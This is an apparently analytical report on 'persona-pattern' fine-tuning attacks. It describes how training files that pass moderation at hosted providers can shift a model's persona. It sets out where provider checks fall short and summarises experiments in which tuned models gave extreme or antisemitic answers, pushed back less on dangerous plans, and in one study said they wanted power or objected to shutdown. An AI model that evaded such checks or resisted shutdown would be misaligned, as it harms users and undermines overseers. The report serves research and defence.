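# Innocuous-looking fine-tuning data crafted to pass moderation and shift a model's persona

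## How hosted fine-tuning is checked, and what the attack assumes

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers a developer wants. A company might use it to make its support assistant keep to a house style, or to teach a small, cheap model to sort insurance claims about as well as a large one. Few companies hold the weights of the strongest models (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes), so many use hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads the examples, and the provider runs the training on its own machines, keeps the weights, and gives the customer access to the resulting model.

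Hosted fine-tuning lets outsiders change a model's behaviour after its maker has finished making it safe, so providers check the jobs. They look mostly for harmful text, and the training file in a persona-pattern attack contains none.

A persona here is a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description of a character would predict across topics. For example, someone who knows that a man is a retired drill sergeant can guess how he will talk about punctuality, cooking and gardening. An aggregate pattern is something a set of examples has in common that no single example reveals. A persona-pattern attack deliberately uses individually harmless examples whose aggregate pattern shifts a model's persona towards another identity, an ideology, or behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

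### What training does with a file of examples

OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide recommends fine-tuning when instructions in the prompt no longer suffice. A customer can train the model on more examples than fit into a single request, then send shorter prompts and keep proprietary data out of them. The methods the guide describes include direct preference optimization, in which the customer marks the better of two answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, and it is the natural choice for an attacker because the customer provides both the prompt and the answer in every example.

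The usual training objective is short enough to write down. With prompts $x_i$, desired answers $y_i$, and weights $\theta$, training looks for weights that make this sum small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the desired answers slightly more likely. The attack relies on the sum covering all $N$ examples, which share one set of weights. The weight changes from different examples add up when they point in the same direction and partly cancel when they don't. Training therefore favours whatever the answers share, including features that nobody would notice in any single answer.

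Training files can be small, since OpenAI and Microsoft both set the minimum at ten examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* warns that ten examples will not noticeably influence a model and recommends hundreds or thousands, but suggests starting with 50 good ones. Microsoft trains with low-rank adaptation, which is faster and cheaper because it learns a small correction to the model instead of changing all of its weights.

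The same Microsoft guide includes a harmless example of a persona. In its sample file, a chatbot called Clippy answers ten general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is largest and who painted the Mona Lisa, correctly but with a sarcastic remark each time. A model trained on enough of these examples would presumably also be sarcastic about subjects the file never mentions, such as tax law. The persona is easy to spot because every example opens with a system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that describes Clippy as factual and sarcastic, and the sarcasm is clear from any single answer. A persona-pattern attack omits this description, and a reviewer can recognize the persona only by reading the examples together.

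### One job, from upload to deployment

Microsoft describes the steps of a fine-tuning job in the most detail. After the upload, the service checks that the file has one record per line, uses the right text encoding and is smaller than 512 MB. These format checks don't examine the content.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the next check, a scan of the training examples for four types of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the scan detects harmful content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. The customer pays nothing and receives a message naming the harm types.

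If the data passes, training runs for minutes or hours, depending on the model and the size of the file. After each epoch (one full pass through the examples), the service saves a checkpoint, which is a complete, usable version of the model. The customer can deploy any of the three most recent checkpoints.

A second check takes place after training and before deployment. An automated system holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and checks its replies for the same four types of harm. If the rate of harmful replies is above an acceptable level, the customer cannot deploy the model and is again told which types of harm were the problem. Microsoft sets the thresholds for both checks, and they are the same even for customers who have arranged looser content filters for ordinary use.

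That description dates from 2025 and covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. According to Microsoft's data-privacy documentation as of May 2026, the company still evaluates tuned models for harmful responses, and the service logs only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable". The documentation doesn't cover the screening of training data, so this section relies on the older description for that step. Logging only the verdict protects customers' privacy, but it also means that if a tuned model later behaves oddly, the log has no further detail about its safety test.

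Once the model is in use, Microsoft filters prompts and replies in real time and monitors for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its terms. If the monitoring flags something, the system may select a sample of the customer's traffic for review, first by AI models and then by employees if necessary. Some customers can get approval to turn off human review.

OpenAI tests for more, assessing the tuned model in 13 safety categories after a job finishes. They include hate and threatening harassment, sexual content, violence, instructions for self-harm, help with illicit acts, sensitive data, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories fell short. OpenAI's guide describes only tests of the finished model and doesn't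 mention screening the uploaded file. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

One of the 13 categories, "propaganda", is close to the subject of this report. In it, OpenAI tests for praise of, or assistance to, ideologies that violate its policies. A model with a crudely extremist persona could well fail this test. A model with a subtler persona might also fail, depending on whether the test questions raise the relevant topics and how openly its answers express the persona.

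Amazon's Bedrock service hosts models that belong to other companies, so its checks enforce the model owners' rules as well as Amazon's own. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), for example, announced that Bedrock customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest and cheapest model. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error message for jobs whose materials automated tests have flagged as possibly inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms, and it advises the customer to review the training data. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated tests of a model's responses can also cause a job to fail, and the customer may still be charged for it. The same document describes classifiers that sort prompts and replies by type of harm while a model is in use, without human review, and these may cover tuned models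 too. AWS does not give the categories or thresholds for its tests of fine-tuning jobs, so outsiders can say little about how strict the tests are.

Google offers supervised tuning of its Gemini models. *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic evaluation that runs after the job. This evaluation is a preview feature that the customer can choose to turn on, so it helps the customer but would not stop a hostile one.

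Nearly all of these checks use *pointwise screening*, which means judging each training example, or each model answer, on its own. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), which proposes an auditing agent as an alternative, puts three existing defences under this heading: filters on the training data, evaluations of the tuned model, and moderation while the model is in use. A test with a pass threshold is still pointwise, because the provider is adding up separate verdicts on many answers. If every answer passes when judged alone, the test counts no failures, however strange the answers look side by side. Amazon's search for "recurring behavior" likewise starts from the scores that its classifiers have given to individual texts. Microsoft's abuse monitoring may reach somewhat further, since it looks at patterns of use, but Microsoft describes it as a search for violations of its terms,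 not for a change in the model's character.

### What OpenAI's withdrawal leaves open

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning platform. According to the timeline published with its deprecation notices, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to create one on May 7, 2026. Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost that ability on July 2. The remaining active customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027.

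Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last fine-tuning jobs. It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond a shutdown date. OpenAI's current documentation lists no model newer than the GPT-4.1 family of April 2025 for supervised fine-tuning, so even before the closure an attacker could not have used that method to give the company's newest models a new persona.

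The dates apply to OpenAI's own platform. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own data centres, and in May 2026 it still listed GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning. It also offered GPT-5 in a private preview that allowed only reinforcement fine-tuning. Google's 2026 tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows developers how to tune the much newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. Exposure to the attack has therefore shrunk at OpenAI and moved with its customers to other hosts. The experiments on OpenAI's service remain informative about hosts that train in much the same way, but those hosts' checks might have given different verdicts.

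Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without using a hosted service. Microsoft's list includes several such models, among them Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Muralidharan (2025), in *Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b Now Available on Managed Compute*, notes that a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, is enough to fine-tune gpt-oss-20b. Someone who trains on their own hardware does not go through any provider's checks.

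An attacker who does the training on their own machine has no filter to pass and could simply use openly harmful data, so harmless-looking examples gain them nothing at that stage. The examples matter again when somebody else does the training. A dataset that an attacker publishes for others to use has to look acceptable to the people who download it, who may well scan it for bad rows as a provider would.

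### What the attacker has, lacks and wants

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker. For the persona-pattern attack on a hosted service, the only assumption is that the attacker has an ordinary customer account or supplies the data to someone who has one.

Such an attacker has full control of the training file. They also choose the base model from the provider's list, can adjust a few training settings, and decide which checkpoint to deploy. Microsoft also lets them fine-tune a model they have already tuned. After deployment, they write the system message and decide where to use the model.

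The attackers do not have the weights, so they cannot edit the model directly or look inside it to see what the training has done. Like everyone else, they can only find out by talking to it. They also cannot see the provider's classifiers or the conversations in which the provider tests the tuned model. The provider returns only a verdict and the names of any categories that failed.

The attacker wants a model that passes the checks and then behaves with users like a character the attacker has chosen. The new character might show in everything the model writes, or only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called a trigger, with the model otherwise looking normal. The uploaded file contains only ordinary text, and the attacker relies on what the model will learn from it. Many other covert attacks instead upload harmful material in disguise.

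An attacker who trains a chatbot to flatter a dictator does little harm if no one else uses it. Microsoft makes a tuned model available only to the customer whose data produced it, so the harm begins when that customer offers the model to others, as a tutor, a news summariser or an assistant on a company's website. Those users cannot see the examples that changed the model, and the product may advertise the well-known model it was built on.

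The customer can be a victim too. Companies buy training data, or have contractors and junior staff prepare it. Microsoft's own permission scheme separates the two jobs: people with the ordinary user role may train a model, and only those with the owner role may deploy it. That is sensible practice. But the owner who approves the deployment may have little to go on beyond the fact that the job went through, and the checks behind that fact were looking for violence and hate speech. (Both scenarios are inferences from how the services work. They are not reports of incidents.)

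The attack's most important assumption is that the model will learn the persona the attacker intended rather than a more mundane pattern in the file, such as the length of the answers. The attacker can't specify this through the service, and whether it happens has to be tested experimentally.

### Three meanings of "innocuous"

"Innocuous" can mean three things when applied to training data, and much of the confusion about this attack comes from conflating them. It can mean that an example breaks no content policy, that a knowledgeable reader would accept the example's answer as true or at least reasonable, or that training on the data does not change a model in harmful ways.

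A reviewer can tell from a single example whether it complies with policy and is factually accurate, but not how it will affect the tuned model. That effect depends on the whole file, the base model and the training settings, so the same row could be harmless in one file and part of the problem in another. The attack exploits this gap with examples that each comply with policy and are accurate, but that together make the tuned model worse.

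The documented checks cover the three meanings unevenly. Microsoft's data screen tests for policy violations. None of the checks described above tests whether the training answers are true, and doing so would not help here, because the attacker can use truthful answers. Only the tests of the tuned model address the effect, so they are more likely to catch a persona-pattern attack. But they cover a limited number of questions, in categories the provider chose in advance, and each answer is judged alone. A tuned model that identifies as someone else breaks no rule on OpenAI's list or Microsoft's until it gives an answer that does.

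Emergent misalignment, a related phenomenon, is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. It shows why complying with a content policy should be distinguished from being correct. The examples may well pass a filter for violence or hate, but each contains a factual error or poor-quality work that a competent reader could find. A stricter pointwise check, such as having an expert grade every answer for correctness, could in principle catch this data, but the same expert would pass every row of a well-made persona-pattern file.

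Fine-tuning data can also make a model less safe without anyone intending it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) starts from the finding that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful, and its authors suspect that most well-meaning developers do not know they are deploying a less safe model. This is the best evidence that data with harmless content can have harmful effects in ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence for the persona-pattern attack, which is supposed to move the model towards a character somebody chose rather than loosen its safeguards in general.

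Moderation can also block honest customers whose data would do no harm. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, describes a fine-tuning job that failed because the service flagged 70 items in the data for violence. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier, and she wrote that it needed the flagged examples. The organisation already had permission to adjust the content filters on deployed models, but this did not cover the training check. If her account is right, the data violated the policy but would have done no harm.

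In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that a model for planning data analyses failed OpenAI's safety tests after training on a dataset that had passed before with the same settings. A reply stated that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this from happening again. Two complaints are only anecdotes, and people whose jobs go through do not post about it. But the complaints make it plausible that stricter checks would reject more legitimate jobs, which any provider that tightens its screening against persona-pattern attacks has to consider. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI, in describing its current checks, discloses how often they reject harmless jobs.

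## Experiments in which harmless-looking data changed a model's outlook

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) is the fullest test of whether harmless-looking data can give a model a chosen persona. Graham and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on small files of questions and answers about a single subject, then asked the tuned models about other subjects. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had given a model a nineteenth-century persona by training it on outdated bird names. Few businesses would upload a file like that, so Graham and colleagues also wanted to try data that a company might plausibly use.

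### The datasets

The main files contain the same 200 economics questions, with answers that are right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced. The right-leaning answers favour free markets and fiscal restraint and are sceptical of government intervention. All the answers are in dry academic prose. The researchers also made a version of each file with the same content in the conversational tone of an ordinary ChatGPT reply.

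Two files of 100 questions about musical taste contain no economics. The answers in one suggest a conservative, working-class American who likes country music, and those in the other suggest a progressive who listens to pop, indie and hip-hop. Another pair, with 150 questions each, contrasts a snobbish lover of classical music with someone open to everything.

The files closest to commercial use are smaller. They contain 62 business and finance questions (again with right- and left-leaning answers), 50 workplace policy questions answered in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant, and 50 pieces of sales advice for food supplements. Three other files cover food safety, and the information in one of them is false.

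Not all of this data fits the strict definition of a persona-pattern attack. An attentive reader can see the slant of a right-leaning economics answer, or of an HR answer, from that answer alone, but can't see that the other 199 lean the same way or how they will affect the model's answers about race. The music files fit the definition better, because a reader can infer little about someone's politics from their liking for country music, but can recognise a character from a hundred answers in the same voice.

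### What "moderation-passing" rests on

Graham and colleagues describe their data as "moderation-passing", but they don't report running a moderation filter over the files, in the main text or the appendices. They used keyword filtering and manual review to check that each file stayed on topic. Those checks rule out stray remarks about race in the economics data, for example, but they don't show how a provider's classifier would score the rows.

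The remaining evidence is that OpenAI's service ran the jobs and the researchers could then use the models. This matters because an attacker needs to get through a real service. But OpenAI's guide describes safety tests only for the finished model, so a completed job may be little evidence about the file. The researchers also got a usable model from the false food-safety file, and that model went along with a user who was skipping insulin. Because the process let this through, passing it is weak evidence that the other files were harmless.

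A scan like Microsoft's would presumably flag little in an essay on tax policy, but the paper contains no test of this.

### How the shift score works

To measure a change in outlook, Graham and colleagues put the same questions to the original and the tuned model and compared the political lean of the answers:

$$\text{shift}(q) = \bar{L}_{\text{tuned}}(q) - \bar{L}_{\text{original}}(q)$$

Here $q$ is a question, and $\bar{L}(q)$ is the average lean of a model's repeated answers to it on one dimension, such as social values. GPT-4.1 is again the judge and scores each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative shift means the model moved right. The shift for a category is the average shift across its questions.

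For example, the researchers held back 25 economics questions from training. The original model's answers averaged 0.54, slightly left of the midpoint, and the answers of the model tuned on right-leaning economics averaged 0.31, a shift of 0.31 − 0.54 = −0.23. This shift was to be expected, because the model had been trained on right-leaning economics. The paper's claim depends on the same calculation for questions about other topics.

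### How far the models moved

Graham and colleagues used ten categories of ideological questions outside economics, including criminal justice, the environment, health, education and history before 1900. The mean shift was −0.19 after training on right-leaning economics and +0.17 after training on left-leaning economics. The right-leaning file had its largest effect on criminal justice (−0.32) and its smallest on cultural taste (−0.13). All ten categories moved in the expected direction for both files, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. (The category figures in the appendix average closer to −0.20 and +0.19, so the second decimal shouldn't bear much weight.)

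The table shows results for the political files. The music shifts are averages of the ten category figures in the appendix. The extreme answers are replies to eight open questions. The mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Training data | Examples | Mean shift | Extreme answers | Mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | – | – | 0% | 94.6% |
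| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | 200 | −0.19 | 28% | 94.1% |
| Left-leaning economics, academic tone | 200 | +0.17 | 1% | 94.5% |
| Right-leaning business and finance | 62 | −0.14 | 8% | 94.7% |
| Left-leaning business and finance | 62 | +0.13 | 0% | 94.4% |
| Workplace policy (HR) | 50 | +0.15 | 0% | 94.9% |
| Right-coded music | 100 | −0.22 | 51% | 95.5% |
| Left-coded music | 100 | +0.15 | 6% | 93.6% |

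The business and HR files produced 73 to 90% of the shift that the corresponding academic economics file did, with far fewer examples. I think this is the paper's most practically important result, because a company could upload such a file with no political purpose. Mathematics scores stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a customer who only tested the tuned model's reasoning would not notice the shift.

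The effect is weaker on subjects further from politics. The right-coded music model shifted by an average of −0.22 on the ideological categories, but among everyday subjects it shifted by −0.18 on daily life and −0.06 on food and drink. The left-coded music model barely shifted on most everyday subjects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes a similar decline after training on openly liberal and conservative conversations, though that training still affected a separate task that measures gender bias.

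### Extreme answers to plain questions

An average shift can hide a small number of very bad answers, so Graham and colleagues also asked eight questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", which name a group or topic without inviting an extreme reply. They sampled 20 answers to each question from every model and had GPT-4.1 label each answer as extreme or not.

The original model gave no extreme answers, while the model tuned on right-leaning economics gave them 28% of the time and the one tuned on right-coded music gave them 51% of the time. The training topics do not explain these answers. When asked about Black people, the economics model attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences and played down discrimination. When asked about Jewish people, the music model claimed that they hold the power antisemites accuse them of holding.

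However, these results come from only eight questions, and a different set could have produced quite different rates. The economics model gave extreme answers to the question about Jewish people 70% of the time but never to those on gay marriage or women in leadership. The confidence intervals are therefore wide, at 7 to 48% for economics and 23 to 80% for music, though both rates are clearly above zero.

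The questions probably also make right-wing extremism easier to detect, since most ask about ethnic or social groups. The left-leaning economics model appears almost free of extremism on them, but on a separate set of 85 prompts that probe far-left views, it scored 0.37 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for the original model. Some of its answers argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it.

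Many of the prompts in that set, and many of the 85 in a matching set on far-right views, push hard for an extreme reply. The right-leaning economics model scored 0.28 on the far-right prompts but slightly more, 0.31, on the far-left ones. The model tuned on "balanced" economics also scored 0.28 on the far-right prompts. When the researchers reran these prompts with five answers each, the balanced model showed a little over half of the right-leaning model's deterioration. So leading prompts seem to partly measure a general willingness to go along with the user. The plain questions are better evidence of a changed outlook, because the balanced model gave no extreme answers to them.

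### The food-safety files

One of the food-safety files gives false, pseudoscientific advice. It isn't innocuous in the sense used here, because a competent reader could reject its answers individually. The model trained on this file gave extreme answers to 69% of the plain questions, and its mathematics score fell by 16.2 points to 78.4%. These results belong with emergent misalignment and aren't evidence of what accurate data can do.

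Another version of the data keeps the accurate content but presents it in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model trained on it gave no extreme answers to the plain questions and kept its mathematics score, but it became worse at correcting people in danger. Graham and colleagues wrote 40 prompts in which users describe dangerous delusions or harmful plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly each model pushed back, from 0 (full agreement) to 1. The original model scored 0.74 and the wellness-toned model 0.58. The supplement-sales model, trained on claims that all have research support, scored 0.59.

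The appendix reports a lower score, 0.51, for the model tuned on right-leaning business and finance questions, although its training data had nothing to do with health. The authors don't discuss this result. The model tuned on academic right-leaning economics moved in the opposite direction, to 0.82, so politics alone can't explain the difference.

For the food files, the judge scores answers from scientific (0) to credulous (1). These shift scores are harder to trust because they also moved on a control set of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, which an ideological change shouldn't affect. The wellness-toned model moved by +0.27 on these questions and the model trained on plain scientific answers by −0.27, so the judge may well have been scoring tone, at least in part. The scores for pushing back are more informative because they measure what the model does when someone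 needs correcting.

### How well the political result holds up

On the political scale the same control questions barely moved. That is good evidence that training didn't just push every answer in one direction.

Another worry is that GPT-4.1 was grading altered versions of itself. Graham and colleagues addressed this by replacing open answers with 159 forced choices between a left-coded and a right-coded option, which a program can score by matching letters. The model tuned on right-leaning economics picked the left-coded option 23% of the time, and the model tuned on left-leaning economics picked it 84% of the time. They give no figure for the original GPT-4.1 on this test, so the results don't show how far each model moved from it.

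Another test used OpinionsQA, a benchmark of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, to compare the models' answers with those of American Democrats and Republicans. Subtracting the similarity to Republicans from the similarity to Democrats gives +0.047 for the original model, +0.072 after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics and +0.008 after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics. By this measure, the original model leaned towards Democrats, and the right-leaning economics data left it about equally close to both parties. Fine-tuning on right-coded music moved the score to −0.058, which is closer to Republicans.

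The effect was weaker on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The mean shifts were −0.04 for right-leaning and +0.09 for left-leaning economics. The researchers used low-rank adaptation for Gemma, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the training settings.

The "balanced" economics file complicates the Gemma result because it moved the model by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning file did. It also shifted GPT-4.1 slightly right, by about −0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-coded implications. I think a simpler explanation is possible. Both original models start somewhat left of the 0.5 midpoint, so training on even-handed answers could pull them towards it, which would count as a move to the right. The balanced Gemma model ended at 0.52, which is consistent with this explanation.

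If that is what happened, the judge's scores for Gemma don't show that right-leaning content had any effect beyond that of even-handed content. In the forced choices, however, the share of left-coded picks fell by 0.18 after right-leaning economics and by only 0.07 after balanced economics. So there is still some support for a rightward effect on Gemma, but it depends on trusting the forced choices over the judge's scores.

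Tone mattered as well as content. When the economics answers kept their substance but sounded like an ordinary assistant, the average shift across categories shrank from about −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-leaning file and from +0.19 to +0.16 for the left-leaning one. The rate of extreme answers to plain questions dropped from 28% to 2%. This suggests that the model picked up something more specific than a set of right-wing opinions, perhaps the persona of an academic who prides himself on saying unwelcome things. Graham and colleagues noticed that the right-leaning economics model would engage with race science when a question framed it academically but resisted conspiracy theories. For the classical-music file, however, the assistant version produced extreme answers slightly more often than the original (12% against 7%).

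The researchers trained only one model per file, and their confidence intervals reflect only variation between questions, so they can't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. They chose the test categories by hand, so they could only find shifts they had thought to look for. They presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and workshops generally review papers less strictly than the main conference. Mixing in generic data weakened the effect. Showing the original model a few training examples in its prompt often shifted its answers in the same direction as training did, but by less.

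The central finding still doesn't look like an accident to me. In several differently built tests, the left- and right-leaning files shifted GPT-4.1 in different directions on subjects the files don't cover. I am much less certain of the exact size of the shift and how much of it comes from politics rather than style.

### Whether an attacker can choose the direction

An attacker needs a particular change in the model, but the classical-music file produced a mixed one. It moved GPT-4.1 to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) but to the left on the environment (+0.08) and non-Western politics (+0.10). Graham and colleagues point out that a snobbish music professor doesn't correspond neatly to right-wing politics. They say on their workshop poster that the models seem to adopt specific personas based on the details of the data, though the researchers don't yet know how this happens.

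Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, reports a clearer failure. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to name favourite sports teams. One copy was trained on 98 examples with teams from coastal US states, and the other on 99 with teams from the American South. Both datasets look innocuous. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative, and he registered nine political questions in advance to test this.

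The answers changed, but not as he predicted. The two tuned models gave similar answers, and neither had a clear partisan lean. Both expressed more support for abortion and for the right to bear arms. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, but the tuned models sometimes gave a 1.

Those numbers may not reflect an outlook. When Terry asked the models to explain their unusual ratings, some answers defended the ratings, while others contradicted themselves, gave a different number as the intended one or made no sense. He suggests that the training may have taught the models to state opinions, since the original model usually denied having any, or may just have made them less coherent. The experiment shows that trivial data can disturb a model's political answers, but it did not produce the southern conservative persona an attacker might have wanted.

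In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), whose results Graham and colleagues also report, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 600 short exchanges in which the assistant claims to be conscious, mixed with 600 generic examples. They tested the tuned model for 20 attitudes and found them in 31.5% of answers on average. The model said it deserved moral consideration in 63% of cases and that it wanted more power in 51%. It objected to shutdown in 25% and to having its reasoning monitored in only 2%.

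Graham and colleagues don't give the original model's rates, so their figures can't show how large the change was. Its direction makes sense, since a character who claims to be conscious might well care about being switched off. But this is a poor example of a hidden pattern, because the new identity is explicit in the training examples. A provider who didn't want its models to claim consciousness could find the data by reading a few rows.

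In a much larger study, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,575 datasets of ordinary-looking questions and answers. Fine-tuning a small model on any one of them makes it show one of eight behaviours more often, including adopting a nineteenth-century persona, acting distressed and resisting shutdown. The researchers also tried the datasets on five other models, and 72% had a measurable effect on all five, so the side effects mostly don't depend on the quirks of one model.

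Ye and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the effects. They showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours training on each dataset would produce. In 63% of trials, the participants named a behaviour that the dataset produced. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets produce several behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which about two thirds of the datasets cause. A human reviewer who reads a file and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned rather little about what training on it will do.

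The collection contains only datasets that worked, so it doesn't show how common such effects are in ordinary data. Ye and colleagues also say that the effects are often modest and that some disappear when they repeat the training. Of the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, 53% affected all five other models, compared with 84% of those that the AI auditors predicted correctly. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

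### How much harm a shift of this size does

It's hard to say what −0.19 means for a user, because the scale comes from the judge and Graham and colleagues didn't test their models on people. The survey comparison suggests that many Americans would find the right-leaning economics model's typical answer unremarkable.

A lean in a model's answers may also persuade fewer people than feared. In a randomised experiment reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), voters discussed policy issues with models. Models told to argue one side moved attitudes by over 10 percentage points more than models without that instruction. The uninstructed models had no detectable persuasive effect, even though models often express strongly partisan positions on particular topics. A model with a persona-pattern lean falls between these cases, because it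 has no instruction to persuade but its answers may be more one-sided than an ordinary model's.

An attacker who runs the product can use the system message to tell the model to argue a case, so fine-tuning may add little if persuasion is the goal. Fine-tuning matters more when a company trains on someone else's data and deploys the model in good faith, because there is no suspicious instruction to find.

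Secrecy could also make the lean more effective, because users of a covertly altered model get no warning that it is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people talked to a model that argued against misconceptions they held. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 if they had first read a strong warning that the model was politically biased.

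I would worry more about the rare bad answers than about the average answer. A homework tutor that responds to a plain question about an ethnic group with race science is unacceptable, even if its views on tax policy are moderate. So is a general-purpose assistant that has become less likely to tell someone to keep taking their insulin. A bot that only answers questions about invoices might have the same persona for years without anyone asking a question that reveals it.

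## Why a model turns a shared pattern into a persona

A model fine-tuned on right-leaning economics answers could learn to favour free markets whenever someone asks about economics, or it could learn to answer every question the way a person with those economic views would. Both fit the training data, since all the questions are about economics. GPT-4.1's answers on crime and culture also changed after this training, so it learned something closer to the second behaviour. The usual explanation is that the second was easier to learn.

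### One change that helps every example

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Predicting well requires some grasp of who is writing. A libertarian economist and a union organiser will finish a sentence about the minimum wage differently, and they will probably differ about policing too. A model that has read enough of both learns which attitudes go together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many such characters during pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

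If so, fine-tuning often begins with a model that can already represent the character the attacker wants. Training can then make all 200 desired answers more likely by moving the Assistant a little towards a character who would plausibly have written them. This is easier than making 200 small adjustments, each suited to one question, because the model has to learn almost nothing new. The Assistant also takes on the character's other opinions, though no example mentions them.

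*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) explains emergent misalignment through the range of personas a model may have learned in pretraining, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the nasty personas because they make bad advice more likely, and the model then takes on their behaviour on other topics too. The argument doesn't require the training answers to be bad. If enough answers shared a fondness for country music, that could also amplify a persona.

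### An idealised example

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how weak evidence accumulates. Suppose an ideal reasoner is trying to work out who wrote a training file. Before reading it, the reasoner puts the odds that the author is one particular character, rather than an ordinary assistant, at 1 to 10,000. Each example is 1.1 times as likely to come from the character as from the assistant. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds after $n$ of them:

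$$\text{odds after } n \text{ examples} = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1.1^{\,n}$$

| Examples read | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds on the character |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 to 9,091 |
| 50 | 117 | 1 to 85 |
| 97 | 10,354 | about even |
| 200 | 190 million | 19,000 to 1 |

A single example barely changes the reasoner's belief. Screening examples one at a time therefore fails, because a reviewer who rejected every example with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 would have to reject nearly any writing that shows some personality.

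A reviewer who reads the whole file has a better chance, but doesn't know which character to look for. Suppose they test a million candidates and want at most a 1% chance of flagging an innocent file. For any one candidate, the chance that an innocent file produces a likelihood ratio of $K$ or more is at most $1/K$. The chance that this happens for at least one of the million is at most $1{,}000{,}000/K$, which is 1% when $K$ is 100 million. The file's likelihood ratio of 190 million just exceeds this threshold.

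So the file contains enough evidence to identify the persona, even after a generous allowance for testing many candidates. But the reviewer lacks a list of candidates that includes the right one, and a good estimate of how likely that candidate would be to write each answer. Small errors in those estimates compound. A reviewer who put the ratio at 1.05 per example would get about 17,000 for the file, far below the threshold, and no human reader can reliably tell 1.05 from 1.1. A language model can calculate these probabilities, but someone has to describe the character to it first. Fine-tuning needs no description, because each step adjusts the weights to make the answers more likely.

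The multiplication is only valid if every example adds new evidence, and real examples often don't. If one person writes 200 answers following the same instructions, the answers will share turns of phrase. After twenty answers in dry academic prose, a twenty-first is expected whoever the author is, so it adds little new evidence. If the 200 examples amounted to only 20 separate pieces of evidence, the combined ratio would be 6.7 and the odds on the character would still be about 1 to 1,500. The reviewer's test would weaken in the same way.

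The reasoner in the example also has only two explanations to choose from. A third might be that the author is an ordinary assistant following a think tank's house style for economics. That explanation makes the economics answers just as likely as the character explanation does, so the likelihood ratio between the two stays near 1 however long the file is. The reasoner would then have to rely on which explanation seemed more plausible before reading the file.

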